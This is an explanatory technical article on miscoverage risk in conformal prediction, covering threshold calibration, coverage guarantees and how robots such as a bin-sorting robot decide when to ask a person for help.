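# Miscoverage risk in conformal prediction sets as a bound on choosing a suboptimal action

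## Acting when the best action is uncertain, and the definition of miscoverage risk

Miscoverage risk is the probability that a set of candidate actions leaves out the best one. The term comes from robotics, and the underlying method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics and machine learning in which a model outputs a set of possibilities instead of a single guess. A machine that cannot determine which action a person wants can keep every plausible action in such a set and act on its own only when one action remains. The safety of this approach depends on how often the set omits the right action. Conformal prediction uses past examples to fix a single cutoff that keeps this frequency below a limit the user chooses, even if the model's confidence is unreliable.

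Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, illustrate the problem with a robot that helps a person sort items from a table into three bins, for vegetables, children's toys and miscellaneous orange things. The person knows the sorting rule, but the robot sees only the bins, their contents and the items still on the table. It can place a crab easily, but a carrot is ambiguous because it is both a vegetable and orange. Two people who had filled the bins in exactly the same way could still disagree about where the carrot goes. A sharper camera would not help, because the robot is missing a fact about the person.

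The robot could always act on the model's most confident answer, a policy Lidard and colleagues tested as a baseline. In their sorting task, it got 88% of single steps right but only 58% of whole runs. In a one-step task with two arms and five bins, it planned correctly 40% of the time. The robot could instead ask about every item, but that would save the person little work. A set of candidate bins lets the robot act on some items, such as the crab, and ask about others, such as the carrot.

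### Scores, sets and the threshold

The method starts with a *score*, the model's number for how plausible a candidate action is. For the carrot, a vision-language model (GPT-4V, which takes images as well as text) answers a multiple-choice question about the bins. The weight it puts on each answer, rescaled to sum to one, becomes the score. In the published illustration, vegetables get 0.55, orange things 0.37 and toys 0.08. The method doesn't require 0.55 to mean that 55 in 100 people would want the vegetable bin, and Lidard and colleagues expect that this generally won't be true. The direction of the scale is a convention, and much of the conformal literature reverses it. The standard example in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) is a score that is large when the model is badly wrong.

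The *prediction set* $C(x)$ contains the actions still in play in situation $x$, and the *threshold* $\lambda$ is the lowest score with which an action enters it:

$$C(x) = \{a : \text{score}(x,a) \ge \lambda\}$$

In the carrot illustration, a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens all the scores together, first changes the top two scores to 0.51 and 0.39. The threshold is 0.38, so two actions remain and the robot asks the person. The figure labels the 0.39 action as the toy bin, which looks like a labelling error because orange was the runner-up before rescaling and the person answers "orange".

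Because the scores add up to one, at most $1/\lambda$ actions can reach the threshold $\lambda$. That allows at most two actions when $\lambda$ is 0.38 and at most one when it is above 0.5. With three bins and a threshold above one third, the set can be empty, which happens when the model spreads its confidence almost evenly. Lidard and colleagues' robot then stops, and the task counts as failed.

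The designers choose the threshold $\lambda$ using a *calibration set* of past situations, which they kept out of the model's training and for which someone has recorded the right action. The calibration rule sets $\lambda$ low enough that the model's score for the right action falls below it in only a few of these situations. Lidard and colleagues used 400 such situations per task. Collecting them on real robot arms took about eight hours, while training the prediction model for each of the simulated tasks took about four hours.

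Those examples are informative about a new situation only if the old and new examples together are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The new situation was then equally likely to appear in any position. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) states conformal prediction's basic guarantee for exchangeable data. If the person tires over the afternoon and starts throwing things into the nearest bin, the examples are no longer exchangeable.

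### The definition

Write $z^*$ for what the person truly wants, their *intent*, and $a^*$ for the *optimal action*, the one that is best for someone who knows $z^*$. Lidard and colleagues define "best" as the lowest expected cost over the rest of the task given that intent. For the carrot this comes down to the bin the person has in mind. Now give the prediction set a loss $L$ of 0 if it contains $a^*$ and a loss of 1 if it does not. The miscoverage risk is the expected loss, and since $L$ takes only the values 0 and 1, the expectation collapses into a probability:

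$$R_{\text{cov}}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[L] = 0 \cdot P(a^* \in C(x)) + 1 \cdot P(a^* \notin C(x)) = P(a^* \notin C(x))$$

A user who accepts a *risk limit* $\alpha$ wants $R_{\text{cov}} \le \alpha$, which is equivalent to the usual conformal requirement that $P(a^* \in C(x)) \ge 1-\alpha$. Lidard and colleagues note that their formula is the standard conformal one with the optimal action in place of the true label. They write the risk as a function of the temperature and the threshold because their procedure may tune both. In their experiments, they set the limit to 0.15 for two navigation tasks and 0.25 for two sorting tasks.

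The probability is taken over what Lidard and colleagues call scenarios. A scenario consists of an environment, a particular person whose intents may shift over time, a cost function and a constraint that the robot must respect. A randomly drawn scenario determines what the robot observes and what the person wants. The designers need not know the distribution of scenarios, but they must be able to sample from it. A limit of 0.25 therefore means that, over many new tables and many new people, the right bin is missing from the set at most a quarter of the time. The limit does not apply to a single carrot and person, for whom the right bin either is in the set or is not.

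The formula also treats the threshold $\lambda$ as fixed. In practice, $\lambda$ depends on which examples were drawn for the calibration set, so any guarantee about the risk has to specify how it accounts for this additional randomness.

The scores do not reliably give the risk either. The two surviving actions in the carrot illustration have scores that sum to 0.90, but such a set does not necessarily miss one time in ten. One of the baselines of Lidard and colleagues relies on this inference, adding actions in order of score until the raw scores sum to the desired coverage. In a simulated task where two cars must get past each other through narrow hallways, this baseline needed a target of 94% to finish 86% of runs. In the sorting task, it finished 76% with a target of 59%. The comparison is inexact for runs of several steps, since finishing a run is not the same event as covering one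 action, but the mismatch goes in both directions, so no fixed correction would work. In the one-step task with two arms, a target of 75% did give 75% in practice. Raw scores can therefore be accurate, but finding out requires checking them against examples, which calibration does systematically.

### Zero risk is easy to reach

A robot that always keeps every action in its set has a miscoverage risk of zero, but it is useless because it has to ask about the crab as well as the carrot. Miscoverage risk alone is therefore not enough to judge a set, and every method in this area pairs it with a measure of set size.

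The full set has zero risk only if the right action is on the list of candidates. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), robots choose among plans that a language model writes on the spot, so the list may not include the right action. They therefore add a catch-all answer, "an option not listed here", which gives every list a right answer. If that answer is the correct one, the person supplies the missing action. Lidard and colleagues instead assume that the person's intent comes from a finite list that the designers fix in advance.

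The threshold $\lambda$ trades risk against set size. Lowering it can only add actions to the set, so the risk cannot increase. Ren and colleagues measure size as the average number of options in the set. Lidard and colleagues prefer to count how often the set contains more than one action, since each such set requires asking the person a question.

There is a good argument for using a single threshold in all situations. If the scores were true conditional probabilities, adding an action to a set would increase the set's size by one and its coverage by the probability that the action is the right one. Including the most probable actions first, across all situations, and stopping at a common cutoff would therefore give the smallest average set size for a given coverage. Ren and colleagues rely on a theorem that establishes this. They suggest that the scores of language models trained on large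 amounts of data may approximate the true probabilities well. If they don't, the sets are larger than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

### From intents to actions

In the work of Ren and colleagues, a language model scores actions directly. In one example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model gives 0.44 to the plastic bowl, 0.41 to the metal one, and less than 0.1 to each of two plans that involve waste bins. Applying a threshold of 0.21 to these scores leaves the two bowl plans in the prediction set.

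The carrot robot works in two stages. Its model scores intents, which are hypotheses about what the person wants, and a separate planner works out the best action for each intent. The planner can be as good as engineering allows because it treats the person's wishes as known for each intent, leaving only the scores to represent uncertainty about them. The drawback is that the scored intents must then be converted into a set of actions, which is easy to get wrong because several intents can lead to the same action.

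Lidard and colleagues illustrate this by adding "produce" to the list of things the person might mean. Vegetables and produce go into the same bin, so the four intents lead to only three actions, and a robot that stopped to find out which of the two words the person meant would waste the person's time. In their two-arm task, an intent is the set of bins the person would accept. Any non-empty subset of the five bins is possible, so there are 31 intents, but they lead to at most five placements because the robot aims for the nearest acceptable bin.

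Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Let the threshold be 0.30 and the scores as follows.

| Intent | Score | Bin |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 0.25 | vegetable bin |
| Produce | 0.20 | vegetable bin |
| Toys | 0.35 | toy bin |
| Orange | 0.20 | orange bin |

One way to build the set is to apply the threshold to the intents and then look up their actions. Only Toys reaches 0.30, so the set contains only the toy bin, and the robot drops the carrot there without asking. The other way is to add up the scores of all intents that lead to the same bin and apply the threshold to the sums. The vegetable bin, which the first method excluded, now has the highest score at 0.45, followed by the toy bin at 0.35 and the orange bin at 0.20. The first two reach the threshold, so the robot asks.

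The text of Lidard and colleagues plainly intends the sums. Their equation 11, read literally, does not deliver them. In the notation used here, with $g(z)$ for the score of an intent and $a(z)$ for the best action under it, the equation puts an action into the set if some intent $z$ satisfies three conditions:

- $g(z) \ge \lambda$, so that the intent passes the threshold by itself;
- $a(z)$ is the action in question;
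- the summed score of all intents that lead to $a(z)$ is at least $\lambda$.

A sum of non-negative scores is at least as large as each of its terms, so whenever an intent passes by itself, the summed score passes too. The last condition is therefore redundant, which leaves the rule that keeps only the toy bin.

This is not a typing error in one draft. The same condition stands in the preprint that Lidard and colleagues revised in April 2024, in their workshop paper and in the version published that July. There are nonetheless good reasons to treat it as a slip. Nobody would define a summed score in order to make no use of it. The accompanying remark explains that the robot should ask only when the predicted actions differ, which is a reason for working with actions throughout. And the later treatment of tasks with several steps lets $z$ range over all intents, not only over those that pass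 by themselves. The proof there depends on it: one line equates "the summed score reaches the threshold" with "the action is in the set". In the table above, the printed version of equation 11 breaks that equivalence, since the vegetable bin has a sum of 0.45 and is still left out. The repair is to drop the requirement that the intent pass by itself:

$$C(x) = \Big\{a : \sum_{z\,:\,a(z)=a} g(z) \ge \lambda \Big\}$$

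The slip matters less for the bound than for anyone writing the code. The printed rule in effect scores each action by its single most plausible intent, using a maximum instead of the sum that the text requires. A maximum is still a legitimate score. If the robot uses it both in calibration and afterwards, the extra misses during calibration lead to a lower threshold, and the limit on miscoverage still holds. The bound fails only if the robot is calibrated with one rule and deployed with the other.

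Using the maximum makes the robot's behaviour depend on how finely the designers divided the list of intents. If they split "vegetables" into two near-synonyms, the vegetable bin can drop out of the set even though nobody's wishes have changed. Using the sum avoids this as long as the synonyms' total score equals the original score for "vegetables".

The difference between the two rules did not matter in the carrot experiment, because there was one intent per bin. In the workshop paper, Lidard and colleagues state that they assume intents and actions are one-to-one in the sorting task. With 31 intents and five bins, the two rules can give different results. Translating intents into actions also appears to help in practice. In a simulated household where a robot and a person fetch objects together, Lidard and colleagues credit the many-to-one mapping and temperature tuning for a large drop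 in the number of questions compared with the method of Ren and colleagues. Their comparison does not separate the two causes, so it does not show how much of the drop is due to the mapping.

### Where the idea comes from

Conformal prediction began in machine learning in the late 1990s, according to Vovk and colleagues in the 2022 edition of *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The first edition (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) described it at length. The method was appealing because it assumed only that the examples were independent and came from one distribution, and nothing about the quality of the model. Ren and colleagues applied it to robots in 2023 by treating the correct next step of a plan as the "label" and having the robot ask for help whenever more than one step remained in the set. The carrot paper, which Lidard first submitted in March 2024, added the layer of intents.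 The carrot robot's prediction set contains actions, and the paper called the probability that the set leaves out the optimal action miscoverage risk and gave it the formula above. Prediction sets used for decisions can also contain possible states of the world, as in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), where the agent picks the action whose worst case over those states is least bad.

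## How a single threshold controls miscoverage

The usual method for choosing the threshold $\lambda$ is *split conformal prediction*, which keeps the calibration set separate from the training data. The original form of conformal prediction used the same data for both training and calibration, and generally required refitting the model for every candidate answer. The split version needs less computation. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, credits Papadopoulos and colleagues with proposing it in 2002.

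### The calibration rule

The designers start with a risk limit $\alpha$ and $n$ calibration examples, each consisting of a situation $x_i$ and its optimal action $a_i^*$.

1. For each example, compute $s_i = 1 - \text{score}(x_i, a_i^*)$. This number is large when the model gave the right action a low score.
2. Sort the $n$ numbers and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If $k$ is larger than $n$, keep every action in every situation.
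3. In a new situation, keep every action whose score is at least $1-q$.

The threshold is therefore $\lambda = 1-q$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the same procedure for labelling images, with the true label in place of the optimal action.

Suppose the sorting robot has 19 calibration items and the limit is 0.1. The model gave the right bin these (invented) scores, from highest to lowest:

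0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52, 0.46, 0.41, 0.34, 0.12.

Subtracting each score from 1 gives numbers from 0.03 to 0.88. With $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, $q$ is the 18th smallest number, $1 - 0.34 = 0.66$, and the threshold is 0.34. The carrot scores 0.55 for vegetables, 0.37 for orange things and 0.08 for toys. Two bins pass the threshold, so the robot asks. A crab scores 0.90 for toys and at most 0.07 for any other bin. Only the toy bin passes, so the robot acts.

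Vovk applies the rule to each candidate action separately, by taking the number of calibration items whose right action scored no higher than the candidate, adding 1, and dividing by $n+1$. The result is a *p-value*, a measure of how unusual such a low score would be for a right action. The set includes every candidate whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$. For the carrot, the p-values are 6/20 for the vegetable bin, 3/20 for the orange bin and 1/20 for the toy bin. Only the first two exceed 0.1, so the set again contains the vegetable and orange bins.

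### Why one number suffices

Since raising $\lambda$ never adds actions, an optimal action that has dropped out of the set stays out as the threshold rises further.

Each calibration example thus has a single switching point, the score of its own right action. For the item that scored 0.34, the loss is 0 at every threshold up to 0.34 and 1 at every threshold above it. The miscoverage risk averages such steps over all situations,

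$$R_{\text{cov}}(\lambda) = P\big(\text{score}(x,a^*) < \lambda\big),$$

and an average of steps that only go up can only go up. If the designers find a threshold with an acceptable risk, every lower threshold is acceptable too. They can look for the highest acceptable value on a single line, without comparing separate designs. A search that also varies the temperature has no such ordering and needs other tools.

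The scores of the wrong actions affect how many actions end up in the set, and so how often the robot has to ask, but calibration doesn't use them.

### The rank argument

The designers cannot compute $R_{\text{cov}}$ because they have seen only $n$ situations. Their rule still works, and Angelopoulos and Bates reproduce the short proof in an appendix.

For a new situation $x_{n+1}$, let $s_{n+1} = 1 - \text{score}(x_{n+1}, a^*)$. This number is well defined, but the robot can't calculate it when it has to act because it doesn't know $a^*$. The prediction set contains $a^*$ exactly when $s_{n+1} \le q$.

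Assume first that no two of the $n+1$ numbers are equal. Because the examples are exchangeable, every ordering of these numbers is equally likely, so the new one is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is no greater than the $k$-th smallest of the old numbers exactly when its rank among all $n+1$ is $k$ or lower. That describes $k$ ranks out of $n+1$, hence

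$$P(a^* \in C(x_{n+1})) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 19 items there are 20 ranks, and the robot covers the right bin in 18 of them, which is 90% exactly.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, so the coverage is also below $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. With 400 examples, the miscoverage risk is therefore less than a quarter of a percentage point below the $\alpha$ that the user was willing to accept.

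Tied scores can only help coverage, but the upper bound on coverage no longer holds when they occur. If a broken model gave every action the same score in every situation, every score would equal the threshold and the robot would keep every action. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a user can break ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

The $n+1$ in the formula matters when examples are scarce. With 10 examples and a limit of 0.1, the formula sets the cutoff at the 10th smallest number. A new situation is then covered in 10 of its 11 possible ranks, a coverage of 91%. A cutoff that covered only 9 of the 10 examples would give 9/11, or 82%, which is below the required 90%.

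The argument holds regardless of the model's quality, but the model must be fixed before calibration starts. If the designers had also trained the model on the calibration items, the right actions for those items would tend to score higher than the right action for a new item, and the new number would land near the top of the order too often. The argument also requires exchangeability, which can fail when conditions change after calibration.

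### Eight examples are too few

With 8 examples and a limit of 0.1, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth smallest number among eight. Setting $q$ to the largest of the eight would not give the required 90% coverage, since the new number falls at or below it in only 8 cases out of 9, or 89%. The robot therefore has to keep every action and ask about everything.

In general, the rule can exclude actions only if $\alpha \ge 1/(n+1)$. A limit of 0.1 therefore requires at least 9 calibration examples, and a limit of 0.01 requires at least 99. With exactly 9 or 99 examples, respectively, $q$ is the largest calibration number, so one oddly labelled example can lower the threshold for all later situations.

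### What a poor model costs

The guarantee holds even when the model is bad. Suppose the scores are pure noise, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 for each of five actions. The right action's score is then below 0.1 in a tenth of situations, so with a miscoverage limit of 0.1 and many examples, the threshold settles near 0.1. Each action passes with probability 0.9, whether it is right or wrong. The set contains the right action 90% of the time, but on average it includes 4.5 of the five actions, so it is nearly useless.

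Ren and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they changed the language model behind their kitchen robot to GPT-3.5, which had a marked bias towards the answers labelled D and E and against A and B. With a target of 85%, its plans still succeeded 87% of the time, the same as with PaLM-2L, the model used in their other experiments. But the average set grew from 2.22 to 2.50 actions, and the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. They ran the GPT-3.5 comparison without the physical robot, so it tests only the plans, which are the part the coverage guarantee applies to.

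### The average over calibration sets and the set actually drawn

The probability $k/(n+1)$ is a *marginal guarantee*, which means it averages over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new situation. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes it as a statement about a predictor before calibration. But a robot in use has one calibration set, and an unlucky draw affects every item it handles afterwards. Ren and colleagues note that relying on the marginal guarantee would strictly require a fresh calibration set for each new situation.

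The true coverage of a robot that has already been calibrated follows a known distribution. Let $F$ be the distribution function of $s$, so that $F(q)$ is the share of new situations whose number is at most $q$, which is the coverage. If the calibration examples are independent and $F$ is continuous, then $F(s_1), \dots, F(s_n)$ are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage is the $k$-th smallest of these draws, and a standard result gives its distribution:

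$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The Beta distribution is a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Neither the model nor the task appears in the formula. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the result from the much older theory of tolerance regions, due to the statistician Wilks. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, works out the exact distribution for data that are exchangeable but not necessarily independent.

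The mean of this distribution is $(n+1-l)/(n+1)$, which equals the $k/(n+1)$ from the rank argument. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the marginal guarantee controls only this mean, and that the lower tail determines how often calibration gives low coverage.

For the 19 items, the true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. It has a 42% chance of being below 90% and an 8% chance of being below 80%. If a hundred firms each correctly calibrated a sorting robot on 19 items of their own, about eight would have a robot that misses the right bin more than twice as often as the limit allows.

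More examples narrow the spread. With 1,000 examples and a limit of 0.1, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and they consider 1,000 examples sufficient for most purposes. The width of the spread shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. More examples reduce the size of the overshoot, but not the chance of exceeding the limit. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, put that chance at 48% for 500 examples and a limit of 0.1, which is higher than the 42% for 19 items.

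Large calibration sets are not always available. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by aircraft design, where engineers want a separate prediction error for each region of the aircraft and some regions have few data points. The marginal guarantee still holds in such a region, but the coverage of the one predictor the engineers have can be far from the guaranteed level.

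### Calibrating at 0.11 to guarantee 0.15

A *calibration-conditional guarantee* deals with the lower tail directly. The user picks a small probability $\delta$ and requires the true risk to stay within $\alpha$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible calibration sets. To meet this requirement, the user runs the same algorithm with a stricter limit $\hat\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and $\delta = 0.01$. In several experiments they set $\alpha$ to 0.15, so they chose $\hat\alpha$ to make the 1% quantile of the Beta distribution at least 85%.

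The calculation is easier to check with a binomial distribution, which is how Vovk states the condition. Let $t$ be the threshold at which the true risk is exactly 0.15. In terms of scores, the algorithm sets $\lambda$ to the $l$-th lowest of the 400 right-action scores, with $l = \lfloor 401\hat\alpha \rfloor$. The risk exceeds 0.15 if this score lies above $t$, which happens when at most $l-1$ of the 400 scores lie below $t$. Each score lies below $t$ with probability 0.15, independently of the others. The requirement is therefore

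$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(400,\, 0.15) \le l-1\big) \le 0.01.$$

The expected number of scores below $t$ is 60. Calibrating at 0.15 gives $l = 60$, and the probability of 59 or fewer is about 48%, which is far too high. At $l = 45$, the probability of 44 or fewer is about 1.25%, still slightly too high. At $l = 44$, the probability of 43 or fewer is about 0.84%, which is low enough. So $\hat\alpha$ must be below 45/401, or about 0.112. A value of 0.11 works because $401 \times 0.11 = 44.11$, which rounds down to 44.

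The correction lowers the robot's average miscoverage to 44/401, or 11%, about four percentage points below the 15% the user would have accepted. It also makes the prediction sets larger, so the robot asks more questions. Without it, one calibration set in a hundred would produce a risk above roughly 19%.

Simpler formulas require larger corrections. Vovk also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its mean, and calls it "somewhat crude". It subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the limit, here 0.076, so the designers would have to calibrate at 0.074. Hultberg and colleagues quote another closed formula, from Duchi (2025), and add their own for designers who keep collecting examples and recalibrating. A correction made for one fixed $n$ gives such designers no lasting protection, because the true risk will almost surely exceed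 the limit again and again as the calibration set grows. The correction from Hultberg and colleagues holds for all calibration set sizes at once with probability $1-\delta$.

With 400 calibration examples, a limit of 0.15 and $\delta = 0.01$, the rules allow the right action to fall below the threshold in the following numbers of examples.

| Rule | Misses allowed among 400 | What it guarantees |
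|---|---|---|
| Split conformal at 0.15 | 59 | risk of at most 0.15 on average over calibration sets |
| Exact binomial or Beta condition | 43 | risk of at most 0.15 for 99% of calibration sets |
| Duchi's formula | 31 | the same |
| Hoeffding formula | 28 | the same |
| Formula of Hultberg and colleagues | 31 | the same, at every size of the calibration set simultaneously |

Any statistics package can evaluate the exact condition, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single calibration set of fixed size.

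Testing the calibrated robot on a finite number of situations adds a second source of random variation. Angelopoulos and Bates give the formula for the combined spread. For a robot calibrated at 0.11 on 400 examples and tested on 200 new situations, the observed coverage has a mean of 89% and a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. A test result of 84% is a little under two standard deviations below the mean, which is weak evidence of a fault in the code.

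### The same rule as a case of conformal risk control

The rank argument is about whether the right action is in or out. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any bounded loss that cannot increase as the set grows. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$, let $B$ be the largest possible loss, and let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average of the $n$ calibration losses. In their notation a larger parameter means a larger set. With the threshold used here, where a lower value means a larger set, their rule is

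$$\hat\lambda = \max\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha \right\}.$$

If no threshold qualifies, the robot keeps every option. The left side is the average loss over $n+1$ situations, assuming the unseen one has the largest possible loss.

For miscoverage, the loss is 0 or 1 and $B$ is 1. The condition becomes

$$\frac{\text{number of misses} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

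With 19 items and a limit of 0.1, this permits one miss. At a threshold of 0.34, the only miss is the item that scored 0.12. At any higher threshold, the item that scored 0.34 becomes a second miss, so $\hat\lambda$ is 0.34, as before. Only one item in 19, or about 5%, falls below a threshold meant for a 10% risk because the rule counts the new situation as a miss in advance. With 8 items, the left side is 1/9 even with no misses, so no threshold meets a limit of 0.1.

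The proof replaces ranks with a comparison. Imagine someone who also knows the loss function of the new situation, and who picks $\lambda'$, the highest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ situations is at most $\alpha$. This choice depends on the collection of loss functions but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new situation is equally likely to be any member of the collection, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ equals the average, which is at most $\alpha$. The designers, who don't know the new loss, assume the worst value $B$ for it. Their threshold $\hat\lambda$ is therefore no higher than $\lambda'$, and a lower threshold cannot increase the loss. Hence

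$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha.$$

The last step fails if the loss can rise as the set grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever limit the user has set. Miscoverage never has this problem. Under continuity conditions, the general rule's risk is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$, which is slightly less tight than the corresponding bound of $\alpha - 1/(n+1)$ for miscoverage. Losses that count several errors, or weight them by severity, use the same formula with a different $L$.

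### When the sets are as small as possible

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove the result on set size that Ren and colleagues rely on. Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the true probability that $a$ is the optimal action in situation $x$. Among all rules with a miscoverage risk of at most $\alpha$, the one with the smallest average set size is

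$$C^*(x) = \{a : p(a \mid x) \ge t\},$$

where $t$ is the same in all situations and makes the risk exactly $\alpha$.

They derive this from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test, but a direct proof takes only a few lines. Let $C$ be any rival rule whose coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. For every situation and action,

$$\big(\mathbf{1}[a \in C^*(x)] - \mathbf{1}[a \in C(x)]\big)\,\big(p(a \mid x) - t\big) \ge 0,$$

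where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If only $C^*$ contains the action, both factors are non-negative. If only $C$ contains it, both are negative. If the two rules agree, the product is zero. Summing over actions and averaging over situations gives

$$\big(\text{coverage of } C^* - \text{coverage of } C\big) \ge t\,\big(\text{size of } C^* - \text{size of } C\big).$$

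The left side is at most zero because $C^*$ has coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ and $C$ has at least that much. So for positive $t$, $C^*$ is no larger than $C$.

One technical condition is that the true probability of the optimal action equals $t$ with probability zero. Otherwise there may be no cutoff with a risk of exactly $\alpha$, and the best rule may have to choose at random whether to include actions whose probability is exactly $t$.

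The theorem assumes that the true probabilities are known. A model's scores can replace them if the scores rank all pairs of situation and action in the same order as the true probabilities do, which is a slightly weaker condition than equality. For example, squaring every score would change the threshold from 0.34 to 0.1156 but leave every set unchanged, because calibration depends only on order.

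Changing the temperature, by contrast, can reorder scores from different situations, because the rescaled scores in each situation must again sum to one. For example, one situation might have three actions that score 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another might have two that score 0.50 each. A temperature that takes the square root of every score before rescaling turns the first three scores into 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27 but leaves the two scores of 0.50 unchanged. The action that scored 0.60 now ranks below the two that score 0.50. The temperature can therefore change the size of the sets even after the designers recalibrate the threshold.

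The rule that minimizes average set size sometimes produces empty sets. According to Sadinle and colleagues, this happens when the limit on miscoverage is generous, when the classes are easy to tell apart, or when a case fits none of them. They propose two repairs. The first fills each empty set with the single answer of an ordinary classifier. In their version with a separate limit for each class, the resulting average set size exceeds that of the best rule without empty sets by at most the probability of an empty set. The second gradually lowers the thresholds until no set is empty, which better reveals truly ambiguous cases. Both repairs only add actions to the sets, so neither can increase the miscoverage risk.

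A user might want more than a small average set size. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that a shared cutoff tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones more than necessary. They describe an alternative called *adaptive prediction sets*, which adds up the scores of all actions from the most plausible down to the right one for each calibration example. If the carrot belongs with the orange things, that total is $0.55 + 0.37 = 0.92$. The designers take the $k$-th smallest total as before, and the rank argument still applies.

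Average set size also doesn't determine how often the robot interrupts someone. Two situations with two candidate actions each have the same average set size as one situation with three candidates and another with one, but the robot asks two questions in the first pair and only one in the second.

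## From coverage to a bound on wrong actions

Calibration keeps the right action in the prediction set in most situations, but someone or something still has to pick one action from the set for the robot to carry out. A limit on miscoverage also limits mistakes only if that action is picked in certain ways.

In KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, the robot carries out an action if it is the only one in the set. Otherwise, the robot shows the set to a person, who picks the right action if the set contains it and halts the robot if it doesn't.

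Lidard and colleagues' carrot robot follows almost the same rule. When it asks, though, the person reveals their intent, and the robot takes the best action for that intent, even if this action was not in the set. When the set is empty, the robot stops without asking.

### Which failures the rule allows

| Prediction set | KnowNo | Carrot robot |
|---|---|---|
| only the right action | acts correctly | acts correctly |
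| the right action and others | asks, then acts correctly | asks, then acts correctly |
| one wrong action | acts wrongly | acts wrongly |
| several actions, all wrong | asks, and the person halts it | asks, then acts correctly |
| no action | asks, and the person halts it | stops |

The robot does the wrong thing on its own authority only when the set has a single member and that member is wrong. Hence

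$$P(\text{acts alone and wrongly}) = P\big(|C(x)| = 1 \text{ and } a^* \notin C(x)\big) \le P\big(a^* \notin C(x)\big) \le \alpha.$$

The first inequality holds because two conditions together can't be more probable than one of them. The second inequality is the calibration guarantee, whether marginal or calibration-conditional.

Lidard and colleagues define nearly the same event in their equation 24, but theirs also includes empty sets. The formula correctly joins the two conditions with "and", but in the next sentence they justify the bound by mistakenly calling the event "the union of two events". A union is at least as probable as each of its parts, so the miscoverage risk would be a lower bound on its probability, not an upper bound.

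KnowNo fails to complete its task in the last three rows of the table, the only rows where the right action is missing from the set. Its completion rate therefore equals its coverage, which is how Ren and colleagues turn a coverage guarantee into a guarantee of task completion. The carrot robot's completion rate is slightly higher than its coverage, because when its set contains several actions that are all wrong, it still asks a question and then chooses the right bin.

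### The person can be wrong

All of this assumes that the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues state this assumption in their proof and acknowledge that their setup leaves out human error. Lidard and colleagues also assume that the robot cannot take a suboptimal action once it has asked.

Suppose instead that the person gives a wrong answer in a fraction $h$ of the situations in which the robot asks. Wrong actions now have two sources, the robot acting alone and the person's mistakes, so

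$$P(\text{wrong action}) \le \alpha + h \times \text{help rate}.$$

If the miscoverage limit is 0.15, the help rate is 67%, and the person gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, the bound rises from 15% to about 18%.

Because of the extra term, a stricter limit can weaken the guarantee, since it usually means larger sets and more questions. Suppose that lowering $\alpha$ from 0.15 to 0.05 raises the help rate from 40% to 90%, and that the person gets a quarter of the answers wrong. The bound then rises from 25% to 27.5%. An error rate that high is implausible for someone who only has to say which bin they had in mind, but quite plausible for someone who has to work out the answer.

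### Choosing from the set without asking

To avoid asking the person, a designer might let the machine choose from a larger set, for example by taking the action with the highest score. The coverage guarantee then no longer limits how often the machine chooses a wrong action.

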